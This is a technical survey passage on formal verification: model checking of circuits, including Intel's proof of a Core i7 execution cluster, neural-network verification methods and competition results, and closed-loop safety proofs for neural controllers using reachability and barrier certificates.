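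Abstraction also reduces the number of states. The tool replaces a circuit with a simpler one that can do everything the original can, and perhaps more. If we keep only b0 and let the other two bits take any value, the counter has two states instead of eight, and the proof still works. Choosing what to discard takes judgement. In *NeuroAbs* (2026), a language model proposes the simplification and a solver checks that the simpler circuit can still do everything the original can.

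Results from the hardware model checking competition, held thirteen times since 2007, give some idea of how many problems the tools can solve. For the 2025 event, described in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025), the organisers removed problems that every entrant solved within ten seconds and sampled from the rest. Given an hour for each of 330 "never" properties, the best tool, rIC3, proved 175 and found violations of 99, leaving 56 undecided. Each answer had to include either a violating run or a certificate of the proof, which a separate program then checked. Across the tracks that used this circuit format, the tools ran for 900 hours and the checks took 33 hours. The checks rejected 9 of 992 certificates, so even mature provers sometimes produce invalid ones.

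### Intel's Core i7 execution cluster

Intel had used proofs alongside testing for years, mostly for arithmetic, before it decided to rely on them for a processor's entire execution cluster. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal et al., 2009) describes the project. The execution cluster carries out the calculations for every microinstruction, the small operations into which a processor breaks its instructions. The cluster implements over 2,700 microinstructions, and the register-transfer-level (RTL) code for a cluster usually runs to a few hundred thousand lines.

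The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people on it at any time. Kaivola and colleagues say this is about the size of an ordinary testing team, or perhaps slightly larger. The team still used simulation for early checks and some stress tests, and as a temporary backup where proofs were late. It dropped coverage-driven testing entirely.

Kaivola and colleagues explain why proving only part of a design would have saved little testing. Engineers who pursue coverage hope that tests aimed at the situations they listed will also hit ones they forgot. If they stop testing the parts they have proved, they lose the accidental hits those tests would have made in the rest of the design.

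The main technique was symbolic simulation. An ordinary simulator puts a 0 or a 1 on each wire, but a symbolic simulator can also put a variable there. If the inputs of an AND gate carry a and b, its output carries the expression "a and b", and one run covers all four combinations of their values. The tool stored these expressions as BDDs. When they grew too large, it could replace some with a value meaning "unknown", which gives an over-approximation of what the circuit does.

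For each microinstruction, and each port through which it could enter the cluster, the team proved a statement of this form:

assumptions ⇒ result = specification(microinstruction, source data)

Direct symbolic simulation was enough to verify most of the operations. For multiplication and division, engineers had to break the calculation into stages and prove each stage correct separately.

Some of the assumptions concerned the cluster's own control logic. To justify them, engineers wrote by hand an inductive invariant with roughly 800 parts. It was so long partly because the chip stops the clocks of idle blocks to save power, so the engineers could not assume that a fact about one block's inputs would pass on to the next. Kaivola and colleagues call finding such invariants "something of a black art".

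Other assumptions concerned signals from parts of the processor that the proofs did not include. Software translated each of these assumptions into a checker, a small program that monitors a simulation and raises an alarm whenever the assumption is false. The checkers ran in full-chip simulations that other engineers were already doing. An alarm meant either that the assumption was too strong, so the proof covered too few cases, or that another part of the chip was behaving incorrectly. Kaivola and colleagues found the checkers extremely useful and corrected many assumptions as a result.

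These checkers could catch only violations that occurred in a simulated run. Full-chip simulation ran at two or three clock cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished processor, so all the simulation before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real operation. The proof for the cluster depended on assumptions that engineers had tested but not proved.

### The bugs that the proofs missed

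Three bugs in the cluster reached silicon, and Intel had to fix them before the processor was ready for production:

- The cluster could pass the result of an integer operation straight to an instruction that stores a floating-point number. If the data was the pattern for negative infinity, the cluster signalled an event incorrectly. The formal specification of the store instruction was incomplete. It treated the event signal as something that could take any value, so the proof accepted the wrong one.
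- The processor core runs two threads, or streams of instructions, at once. If both announced at the same moment whether they were in 64-bit mode, the cluster recorded one thread's value for both. The team had not yet done the proof for this logic when the design went to the factory.
- For certain memory accesses at the edge of the valid address range, the processor reported the wrong kind of fault. The execution cluster correctly followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself did not produce the result that Intel's architecture requires.

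Full-chip testing caught two more bugs before manufacture. One was in logic whose proof was still unfinished. The other made the processor raise a flag when it should not have. The designers and the verifiers had both reused material from an earlier project and missed the same intended change, so the design matched an outdated specification.

None of the five bugs was in logic that the team had proved against a correct specification. Kaivola and colleagues think that automatically comparing their specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of them.

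The execution cluster had fewer bugs reach silicon than any other cluster in the design. This is good evidence that proof can replace most testing in that cluster, but weaker evidence that proof would do better than testing in the others, because the clusters do different jobs and arithmetic has unusually clear right answers. Intel kept using the method, and Seger (2015) reports in *Formal Hardware Verification* that the company came to routinely prove all of the cluster's microinstructions correct, by then more than 3,000. He adds that the capacity of the tools was growing more slowly than the designs, and that ways of dividing up a proof broke easily when a design's structure changed.

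### Why this was possible, and what a network lacks

The cluster was far too large to prove all at once, but engineers could divide it into microinstructions and execution units and treat them separately. Clusters were also the smallest parts of the processor with clean, well-documented interfaces. The instructions visible to programmers had written specifications that filled two volumes, and the team could reuse proofs from earlier processors. When a proof got stuck, a verifier could ask the designer why two signals never carried a 1 at the same time, and the answer might become part of the invariant.

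A trained network has little of this. The cruise controller described earlier has only a hundred hidden units, but each unit receives a signal from every unit in the layer before. Cutting the network between two layers gives an interface of twenty numbers, and nobody has written down what any of them means or what range it should stay in. No designer can supply this information, because the training procedure set the weights to improve a score.

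Such a network is simpler than the cluster in that it stores nothing between decisions, so engineers can check a single decision without looking for an invariant. They still need an invariant to prove a property of the closed loop, where the stored state is the position and speed of the cars.

### Networks that propose proofs

Finding an invariant is hard, but checking one takes only a few solver queries. A neural network can therefore propose invariants without having to be trusted. If a proposed invariant is wrong, the solver rejects it, and the tool ends up with no proof rather than a false one.

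*Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to "eventually" properties. The usual proof of such a property is a ranking function, which gives each state a number that must fall at every step until the awaited event happens. The number cannot fall forever, so the event must happen. To prove that our counter eventually reaches 6, we could assign 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the states 0, 2, 4 and 6.

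In their system, the ranking function is a small neural network with hidden layers of eight and five units. The researchers simulated each circuit from random states and trained the network until its output fell wherever it should on every recorded step. They then rounded its weights to fixed-point numbers so that a solver could handle the network and the circuit in the same exact arithmetic. The solver searched all possible steps, not just the recorded ones, for one where the output should have fallen but didn't. If it found one, the system added that step to the training data and started again.

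The researchers tested this on 194 properties of ten standard designs, allowing five hours for each property. Their system proved 180. The better of two commercial tools proved 156, and the academic tools nuXmv and ABC proved 117 and 57. On one design, a video controller, training got stuck every time and the system proved none of the ten properties, while the commercial tool proved them all.

A ranking function is not always enough. The counter's odd states cycle through 1, 3, 5 and 7 without reaching 6, and no ranking function can decrease at every step of a cycle. The proof therefore also needs an invariant to show that the counter never enters an odd state. In *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2025) use one network for both the ranking function and the invariant. A state belongs to the invariant if the network's output is at or below a threshold,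 and inside the invariant the output serves as the rank. For the counter, the network could output 10 for every odd number, with the threshold at 3.

This version uses a constraint solver instead of gradual training to choose the weights. The researchers compared it with three conventional tools on 634 properties, again with five hours for each:

| Kind of property | Number of properties | Neural certificate | nuXmv | ABC | rIC3 |
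|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | 206 | 190 | 206 | 206 | 196 |
| "Eventually" | 219 | 192 | 180 | 78 | 110 |
| Both combined | 209 | 172 | 154 | 96 | 129 |

The network helps where a proof needs a ranking function. For plain "never" properties, such as the counter's, two of the older tools proved every property, but the neural system did not prove all of them. The researchers acknowledge that the designs were at textbook level, and the results don't show that the method would work on something the size of Intel's cluster.

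Language models can propose invariants too, and they can read the RTL. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this might help. A circuit adds three numbers in two orders and must get the same total both ways. An engineer would see that two intermediate sums are always equal, which completes the proof. Standard IC3 has to express that equality through statements about individual bits, and how many it needs grows exponentially with the width of the numbers.

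Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2025), in *Large Lemma Miners*, asked six language models for lemmas on 109 tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 94 when it could revise its proposals after feedback. Between them, the six models solved 98. About a fifth of Opus 4.7's lemmas failed the first check, but the checker discarded them, so they did no harm. The models solved 27 of the 31 tasks classed as challenging, but this is less impressive than it appears, because a task qualified if any one of three conventional tools failed to prove it in ten minutes. Within an hour, at least one of those tools proved 30 of the 31.

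Su and colleagues ran a harder test, starting with 222 checks that three small processor cores follow the specification of RISC-V, an open instruction set. They removed the 146 that conventional tools could prove in five hours. GPT-5.2 proposed invariants for the other 76 and revised them whenever the solver returned a counterexample to induction. The researchers did not let it edit the design or add assumptions, since either could make a false property provable. The system proved all 43 remaining checks on two of the cores, including one only after the time limit. These checks replaced multiplication and division with simpler operations.

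The system failed on eight further checks that used actual multiplication and division, because its solver works on individual bits and 32-bit multiplication produces formulas too hard for it to solve. It also proved none of the 33 checks on the third core, which processes numbers one bit at a time. A wrong invariant for that core may hold for close to a hundred cycles before it fails, so the bounded search meant to reject bad guesses often missed them.

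## Proving properties of a trained network on its own

A network calculates with numbers rather than the bits a model checker works on, and a property of a network usually covers a whole region of inputs. The third ACAS Xu property, for instance, applies at every distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. A network verifier can't try those distances one at a time, so it has to bound the network's outputs over the whole region.

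### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the networks that verifiers can handle consist largely of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into 0. It is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Here is a network with two of them:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Each input can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5. Let a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂.

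The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which follows the range of each quantity through the network. Both a and b lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. a and b cannot both equal 2, because the first requires x₂ to be 1 and the second requires it to be −1. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima anyway because it ignores how a and b are related.

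A linear relaxation keeps part of that record. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) is flat at 0 until z = 0 and then climbs to 2. A straight line joining its two ends never falls below it, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. The line and the graph enclose a triangle, which is why researchers call this the triangle relaxation. Using the line for both ReLUs gives:

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This time x₂ cancels out, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. That is still above 2.5.

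To go further, the verifier has to treat a ReLU's active and inactive cases separately, since within each case the ReLU is exactly linear. If a is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y is at most 2. If a is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs a itself, but the relaxation of the second still allows y to reach 3, at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The verifier therefore splits that case again:

| Case | y equals | Largest possible value |
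|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 0 | ReLU(b) | 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | a + b = 2x₁ | 2 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | a = x₁ + x₂ | 2 |

The three cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. Since y equals 2 whenever x₁ is 1, the bound can't be lowered.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is the general form of this procedure. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, bounds each part, and keeps splitting the unproved parts until none remain, it finds a counterexample, or time runs out.

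α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier of this kind, first looks for a counterexample, as Li and colleagues describe. It starts from many inputs and repeatedly shifts each one in the direction that brings the network closer to a violation, without leaving the permitted region. If this fails, it computes bounds once without splitting, and only then begins to branch.

The tool computes the bounds by linear bound propagation, the method of the original CROWN verifier from 2018. It starts with the formula for the output and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every ReLU with a straight line, above or below the graph depending on the sign of the ReLU's weight in the formula, and then substitutes the weighted sum for the ReLU's input. When it reaches the network's inputs, it has a formula like x₁ + 2, whose maximum it can read off. This takes about as much computation as one gradient computation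 in training, and a graphics processor can do it for tens of thousands of subproblems at once.

The line above a ReLU is fixed by its endpoints, but the line below can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. In the example, slopes of 0 give the exact lower bound y ≥ 0, while slopes of 1 give the much looser bound y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes to get the tightest bound it can. β-CROWN also includes the conditions from earlier splits, such as "a ≥ 0", in the calculation.

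A verifier can also split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Li and colleagues recommend this for control problems, which have few inputs. One of their rules is to cut the input with the greatest influence on the current bound. In the example the bound is x₁ + 2, so the tool cuts x₁:

- For x₁ from −1 to 0, the new bound is 1.33, and this half is finished.
- For x₁ from 0 to 1, it is 2.67, so the tool cuts again at 0.5.
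- The two quarters have bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, and the proof is complete.

Cutting x₂ first would have left both halves at 2.67. But halving the inputs would never prove the property y ≤ 2. One box always contains the corner where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and a can be positive or negative within that box, so the bound approaches 2 but always stays above it. Splitting the ReLUs proved the same property in three cases. Splitting inputs is also impractical for images, because cutting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image once would produce 2^3072 boxes.

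### The exponential worst case

Each ReLU can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows 2^300 combinations, as many as the states of a circuit with 300 stored bits. Real proofs need far fewer cases, because the bounds often show that a ReLU is active, or inactive, throughout the region, so the verifier need not split it. How many cases remain depends on the network and the property. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that modern tools can still need time exponential in the number of units.

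There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Katz and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on the Reluplex tool, proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as the problem that SAT solvers address. The core of the argument fits in one formula. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A ReLU can therefore compute "p or q or r", and a layer of them can test a whole list of such conditions. A few more ReLUs can detect inputs that lie strictly between 0 and 1, so that the property can exclude them. Asking whether the network can output "all conditions met" is then the same as asking whether the conditions can all hold at once. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every SAT problem, and nobody knows an algorithm that is.

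Reluplex extended the standard algorithm for linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs and split them only when necessary. On the ACAS Xu networks it took from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 verification competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with less than two minutes allowed for each. Better bounds have removed most of the splits these networks used to need, though the problem is as hard in theory as it was in 2017.

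### The same search in a circuit and in a network

A SAT solver working on a circuit also splits into cases. It picks a signal, assumes that it is 1, and works out what follows. If that leads to a contradiction, it tries 0. Modern solvers are fast because they learn from contradictions, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning.

*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) brought this technique to networks by joining a SAT solver to an existing verifier, Marabou. The SAT solver chooses which ReLUs to treat as active or inactive, and Marabou checks whether any input fits those choices and violates the property. Suppose the solver has fixed ten ReLUs and Marabou finds no such input. On its own, this result rules out only one of the 1,024 combinations of settings for those ReLUs. But if Marabou's proof used only the settings of the third and seventh, the solver can rule out every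 combination with that pair of settings, which is a quarter of the total.

Circuits suit this kind of search better than neural networks do. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 regardless of its other inputs, so a single assumption can settle a long chain of signals. A ReLU takes a weighted sum of many earlier units, and fixing one of them usually just narrows the range of the sum. This may partly explain why clause learning has not dominated network verification as it did SAT solving. Isac and colleagues say that most network verifiers are not built around it. NeuralSAT, which is built around clause learning, came second in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and fourth in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both times.

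### How the tools did in 2026

Cordeiro and colleagues count more than a dozen network verifiers. Thirteen entered the 2026 competition, each running on rented computers of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, where an instance is one network, one property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 150, and running out of time lost none. The organisers scaled the results so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100 points.

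If one tool reported a proof and another reported a violation, the second had to supply a counterexample. The organisers ran the network on it to see whether it was valid. These are the results for the top four tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds but never splits:

| Tool | Properties proved | Violations found | Total | Incorrect or unsupported answers | Score |
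|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 | 1,726 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 | 665 |

SuperSimple found most of the violations but proved only about a quarter as many properties as the winner. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of splitting, because several of the image benchmarks exclude instances that simple bounds could prove.

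The winner settled 94% of the instances, but that figure should also be read with caution. Nearly a third of all instances come from a single benchmark whose networks have just 128 hidden units, and teams could tune their tools to the many benchmarks that date from earlier years. Ladner and colleagues list reducing such tuning among their aims for future competitions.

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. (Bak is also an author of the competition report.) It combines methods from earlier verifiers with a fast branch-and-bound routine that its developers think may be new. The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. These results are good evidence that AI-written code can match the best verifiers, many of which took research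 groups years to build, but weaker evidence that the code is free of errors, because the competition can't detect every error.

### Which errors the competition can detect

Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer. A new tool called Agate gave the most, 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, including 86 on the largest benchmark. It solved 89% of that benchmark, but the bad answers reduced its score there to zero.

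The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they already know the right answer. Two benchmarks have known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic formulas, half of which can be satisfied, into networks using the construction from the Reluplex paper. Four tools got all 100 right, and SuperSimple got 14 wrong. SoundnessBench contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN's one error and eight of NeuralSAT's errors occurred on SoundnessBench.

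The benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, has no such safeguard. Its designers removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not expose faulty verifiers. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 remaining instances and received full marks, whereas α,β-CROWN reported 123. The competition has no way to tell whether the 77 proofs reported only by ACT are valid. They may be, but ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks and finished tenth overall.

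Two tools can contradict each other without either losing points, because the rules allow this when a counterexample is valid only within a small numerical tolerance. In a smaller second track, one benchmark on adaptive cruise control has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of them and Vibecheck found violations in 17, so at least one instance was reported as both proved and violated.

### How large the verified networks are

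A network's parameter count can be a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. The largest network in the main track is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerns small changes to the pixels of one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. Under such small changes, most ReLUs are always active or always inactive, so the verifier has few to split into separate cases. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance.

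The vision transformers are far smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to be proved is that the classification stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255, a change too small to see.

The closest benchmark for networks that control a system is cersyve. Its properties must hold over the entire range of states, not just around one example, which makes them much more useful for safety. Its systems have two to six state dimensions, and the networks have a few thousand parameters. It has only twelve instances, and three tools solved them all. A benchmark on the stability of a small simulated drone was harder for most entrants. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any property.

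The one benchmark about language covers questions that people might ask a chatbot, such as whether it is human. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier examines only the small network, not the language model. It proves that the network assigns the same class to every list within a box that contains several rewordings of one sentence. Other rewordings may fall outside the box.

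Even networks trained to be easier to verify can take too long to check. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with the best available methods for this and used α,β-CROWN to check the robustness of each on 10,000 test images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out. That is only 5%, but those checks used about 35 days of computing, and the rate for one network was 14%. The training also reduces accuracy. The two networks trained to withstand the largest changes classified only 57% to 58% of unaltered images correctly.

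The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network computes its function. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same outputs but has more ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive. The rewrite doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder for verifiers to prove.

### Finite, but hard to divide

Hardware verification assumes a design with finitely many states, and a deployed network technically qualifies because it stores each number in a fixed number of bits. An ACAS Xu network takes five inputs, which at 32 bits each can have 2^160 combinations of values. The case split also gives a finite description, since a ReLU network is one linear formula for each combination of active and inactive units. The difficulty of these proofs therefore doesn't come from continuous inputs.

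A chip, like a trained network, has finitely many states, but Intel's engineers could prove the execution cluster correct only because they could also divide it into parts with their own specifications.

The two-ReLU example shows what such a division would be worth. Interval arithmetic in effect cuts the network between its layers and describes the connection as "a is between −2 and 2, and so is b". With that description, the best provable bound is 4. A better one is

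|a| + |b| ≤ 2

which is true because |a| + |b| is always twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Given this fact about the first layer, the second layer needs one line: y ≤ |a| + |b| ≤ 2. This proves the exact maximum without any relaxation or case split.

We can find that fact because the network has two inputs and simple weights. Nobody has such facts for the layers of a trained network like the cruise controller. A verifier computes bounds for every layer, and these act as temporary specifications. But the bounds apply to only one region of inputs and don't show what a unit is for, so an engineer can rarely reuse them for the next property. This may change, because the NeuralSAT team has published a method for proving networks in parts.

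For now, the dependable way to divide the proof is to separate the whole network from the rest of the system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how this works. Engineers choose a specification for the network that is strong enough to make the surrounding system safe. A network verifier proves that the network meets this specification, and engineers use a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments written by people, for the rest of the system. This keeps the weights out of the larger proof. The network itself is not divided, so the verifier must still handle the full case split inside it.

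### Proofs that another program can check

A network verifier is a large program that uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and it may have bugs. Proving such a program correct is usually impractical. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof of each answer for a much simpler program to check, as SAT solvers already do.

A counterexample is enough to prove a property false, since anyone can run the network on it. To prove a property true, the verifier has to record its tree of case splits and show that no violation is possible in any final case. For the two-ReLU network, the tree is the table of three cases. A violation would require y > 2.5. In the second case y = 2x₁, and doubling the condition x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, which contradicts y > 2.5. The verifier only has to record which conditions to combine for this case and what to multiply each one by. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers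 exist whenever a set of linear conditions is contradictory. The checker confirms that the cases cover all possibilities and does the arithmetic, without any searching.

These proofs can be huge, because verifiers record every intermediate bound in case they need it later. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, traced which bounds each contradiction depends on and deleted the rest. Averaged over each benchmark, the proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking them took 30% to 88% less time. The verifier ran 7% to 20% slower. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, producing proofs also requires switching off some of the shortcuts that make verifiers fast, because those shortcuts have no proof format yet.

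PICID writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers for logic solvers can read. The proofs don't cover PICID's first stage, which simplifies the network and the property. In tests, over 99% of the proofs passed. PICID also gave one wrong answer, and the proof showed which steps might have caused it. The checker uses exact arithmetic and is much smaller than PICID, but nobody has proved it correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for Marabou's proofs that is proved correct, but it doesn't support some basic optimisations, which limits it to small networks.

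The hardware model checking competition already requires a certificate with every answer. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal for network verifiers. Certificates would settle disputes like the one over ACT's 200 transformer proofs, but PICID's present format can't be used for these proofs because it covers only networks built from ReLUs. Transformers also contain other operations, such as the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions.

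## Proving that a controller and the system it steers stay safe together

A network verifier might prove that a cruise controller brakes as hard as it can whenever the car ahead is less than 8 metres away, but a car whose controller satisfies this property can still crash, because 8 metres may be too late to start braking. Suppose the car is closing on the one ahead at 10 metres per second, and full braking reduces that closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. The car needs two seconds to stop closing, and at an average closing speed of 5 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres in that time. If the gap is only 8 metres when braking starts, the cars collide after 1.1 seconds, at a closing speed of about 4.5 metres per second.

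Aircraft controllers have had the same problem. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note that several groups proved properties of networks for the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems. But other researchers later found flights in which such networks led aircraft into near mid-air collisions.

### A gap that stays large enough

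A car closing at speed v, with braking a, needs v/a seconds to stop closing. Its average closing speed over that time is v/2, so it uses up v²/2a metres. While the cars are getting closer, it can avoid a crash only if:

gap > v²/2a

If the cars are moving apart, any gap above zero will do.

The requirement "the gap is above zero" is not an inductive invariant. A gap of 8 metres at 10 metres per second satisfies it and leads to a crash, just as the counter's state 3 satisfied "not 5" and led to 5. The stronger condition works because both sides of the inequality shrink at the same rate under full braking. A car with a gap of 12 metres at 10 metres per second has 2 metres to spare. One second later, the gap is 4.5 metres and the closing speed is 5 metres per second, which requires 2.5 metres, still leaving 2 metres to spare.

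The controller doesn't have to brake fully all the time. If it decides ten times a second, coasting for one step at 10 metres per second uses up a metre, so it may coast if the gap is more than 11 metres. It may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for one step if the gap is more than about 11.4 metres. In every state that satisfies the invariant, the controller must choose an action after which the invariant still holds. If a verifier proves this property of single decisions, the car never hits the one ahead, however long the drive, provided the equations for the two cars are right.

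### Following every run at once

Few plants have an invariant that fits on one line. The usual alternative is reachability analysis, which works much like collecting the reachable states of a circuit:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible starting state.
2. Use bound propagation to find the range of actions the network can choose anywhere in that set.
3. Push the set and the range of actions through the plant's equations, to get a set that contains every state at the next decision.
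4. Check whether that set, or the motion leading to it, touches an unsafe state. If not, repeat from step 2.

Suppose the gap is between 20 and 21 metres and the closing speed is between 1 and 2 metres per second. The controller acts once a second, and when the closing speed is v it brakes at v metres per second squared. Every car therefore stops closing after exactly one second, and the gap settles between 19 and 20.5 metres. A tool that stores only a separate range for each quantity gets this instead:

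| Time | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 to 2 | 20 to 21 |
| 1 s | −1 to 1 | 18.5 to 21 |
| 2 s | −2 to 2 | 17 to 22.5 |
| 3 s | −4 to 4 | 14 to 25.5 |
| 4 s | −8 to 8 | 8 to 31.5 |
| 5 s | −16 to 16 | −4 to 43.5 |

After five seconds the tool can't rule out a crash, because its ranges don't capture the fact that the cars closing fastest also braked hardest. The next step therefore includes an impossible car that closed at 2 metres per second and braked at only 1, and the error doubles in that step.

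*Closing the Loop* describes a remedy, symbolic reachability, in which the tool expresses each later state in terms of the starting state. In the example, the closing speed after one second is v − v, which is 0, and the error disappears. For a trained network, the tool has linear bounds instead of an exact formula, so some error remains and can build up. Other tools use sets with slanted or curved sides, which can also record how quantities are related. A tool can also cut the starting set into pieces, but this takes a lot of computation. In the example, halving the range of speeds postpones the failure by only one second.

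Model checking of a finite circuit always ends in principle, but reachability analysis may not end for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a gear change. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) cites the result that reachability is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, so no algorithm can correctly determine for every such system whether it can reach a bad state. Continuous variables can serve as unbounded counters, which lets a hybrid system simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Some restricted classes are decidable, including certain linear systems. For the rest, tools over-approximate the set of reachable states and sometimes return "unknown".

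### What closed-loop tools can prove

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a friendly competition in which five tools attempted twelve benchmarks. The networks had at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons, making them far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can handle when they check a network without the system it controls.

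All five tools verified the cruise control benchmark, in 0.07 to 27 seconds. In that benchmark the car ahead brakes suddenly, both cars' starting speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second, and the proof covers five seconds of driving. A small drone with twelve state variables was much harder. CORA took 30 seconds to prove that the drone reaches and holds its target height, while CROWN-Reach split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after each starting range was shrunk to a hundredth of its size.

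On a benchmark where a robot has to get past an obstacle, CORA took 423 seconds to check a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2 seconds to check one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark in its original form. The benchmark has only four state variables and simple motion, but the permitted speed depends on distance through a nonlinear formula that the tools handle badly. Another benchmark, a pole balanced on a cart, requires 500 decisions in ten seconds, so errors can build up over many steps. CORA solved it with every starting range reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

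*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, brings the branch and bound of network verifiers to this problem. Its tool, CLIPPER, encloses the plant's equations between linear bounds, so that it can treat the whole run as one large network containing a copy of the controller for every step. It can then split a neuron in any copy, or split the range of a state variable partway through the run. These are some of the results, with those of CORA, the strongest rival in the test:

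| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | no result |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation, first controller | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no result | no result |
| Drone | 12 | 50 | no result | no result |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold. For the four that don't, it computed the reachable sets, taking 15 seconds for an aircraft with twelve state variables. CORA handled eight of the twelve. The comparison probably favours CLIPPER, because the researchers replaced continuous motion with a series of short straight steps and had to adapt some of the other tools to this. CROWN-Reach had proved the original cruise control benchmark in 2.5 seconds but failed on the adapted version, and CORA had solved the original drone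 benchmark.

### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

These proofs cover only seconds of operation, whereas an invariant covers any length of time. Control engineers often write an invariant as a barrier certificate, a function B that is negative in every starting state and zero or more in every unsafe state. The closed loop must never lead from a state where B is negative to one where B is zero or more. For the braking example, B could be v²/(2a) minus the gap.

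A Lyapunov certificate proves that the system settles at a target. It is a function V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every run. It resembles the ranking functions that prove "eventually" properties of circuits, except that those count down in whole numbers and so must stop after finitely many steps, while V can shrink forever without reaching zero. For example, if V = v², where v is the closing speed, and a controller halves v every second, then V falls to a quarter of its value each second, and the car gets closer to matching speeds without ever exactly matching them.

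Researchers often train a second network to serve as B or V, and must then prove that the conditions hold over the whole region of states. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that such proofs for continuous-time plants had not gone beyond simple linear controllers. Tools have since improved. In 2026, two network verifiers completely solved the drone stability benchmark, which checks a Lyapunov condition.

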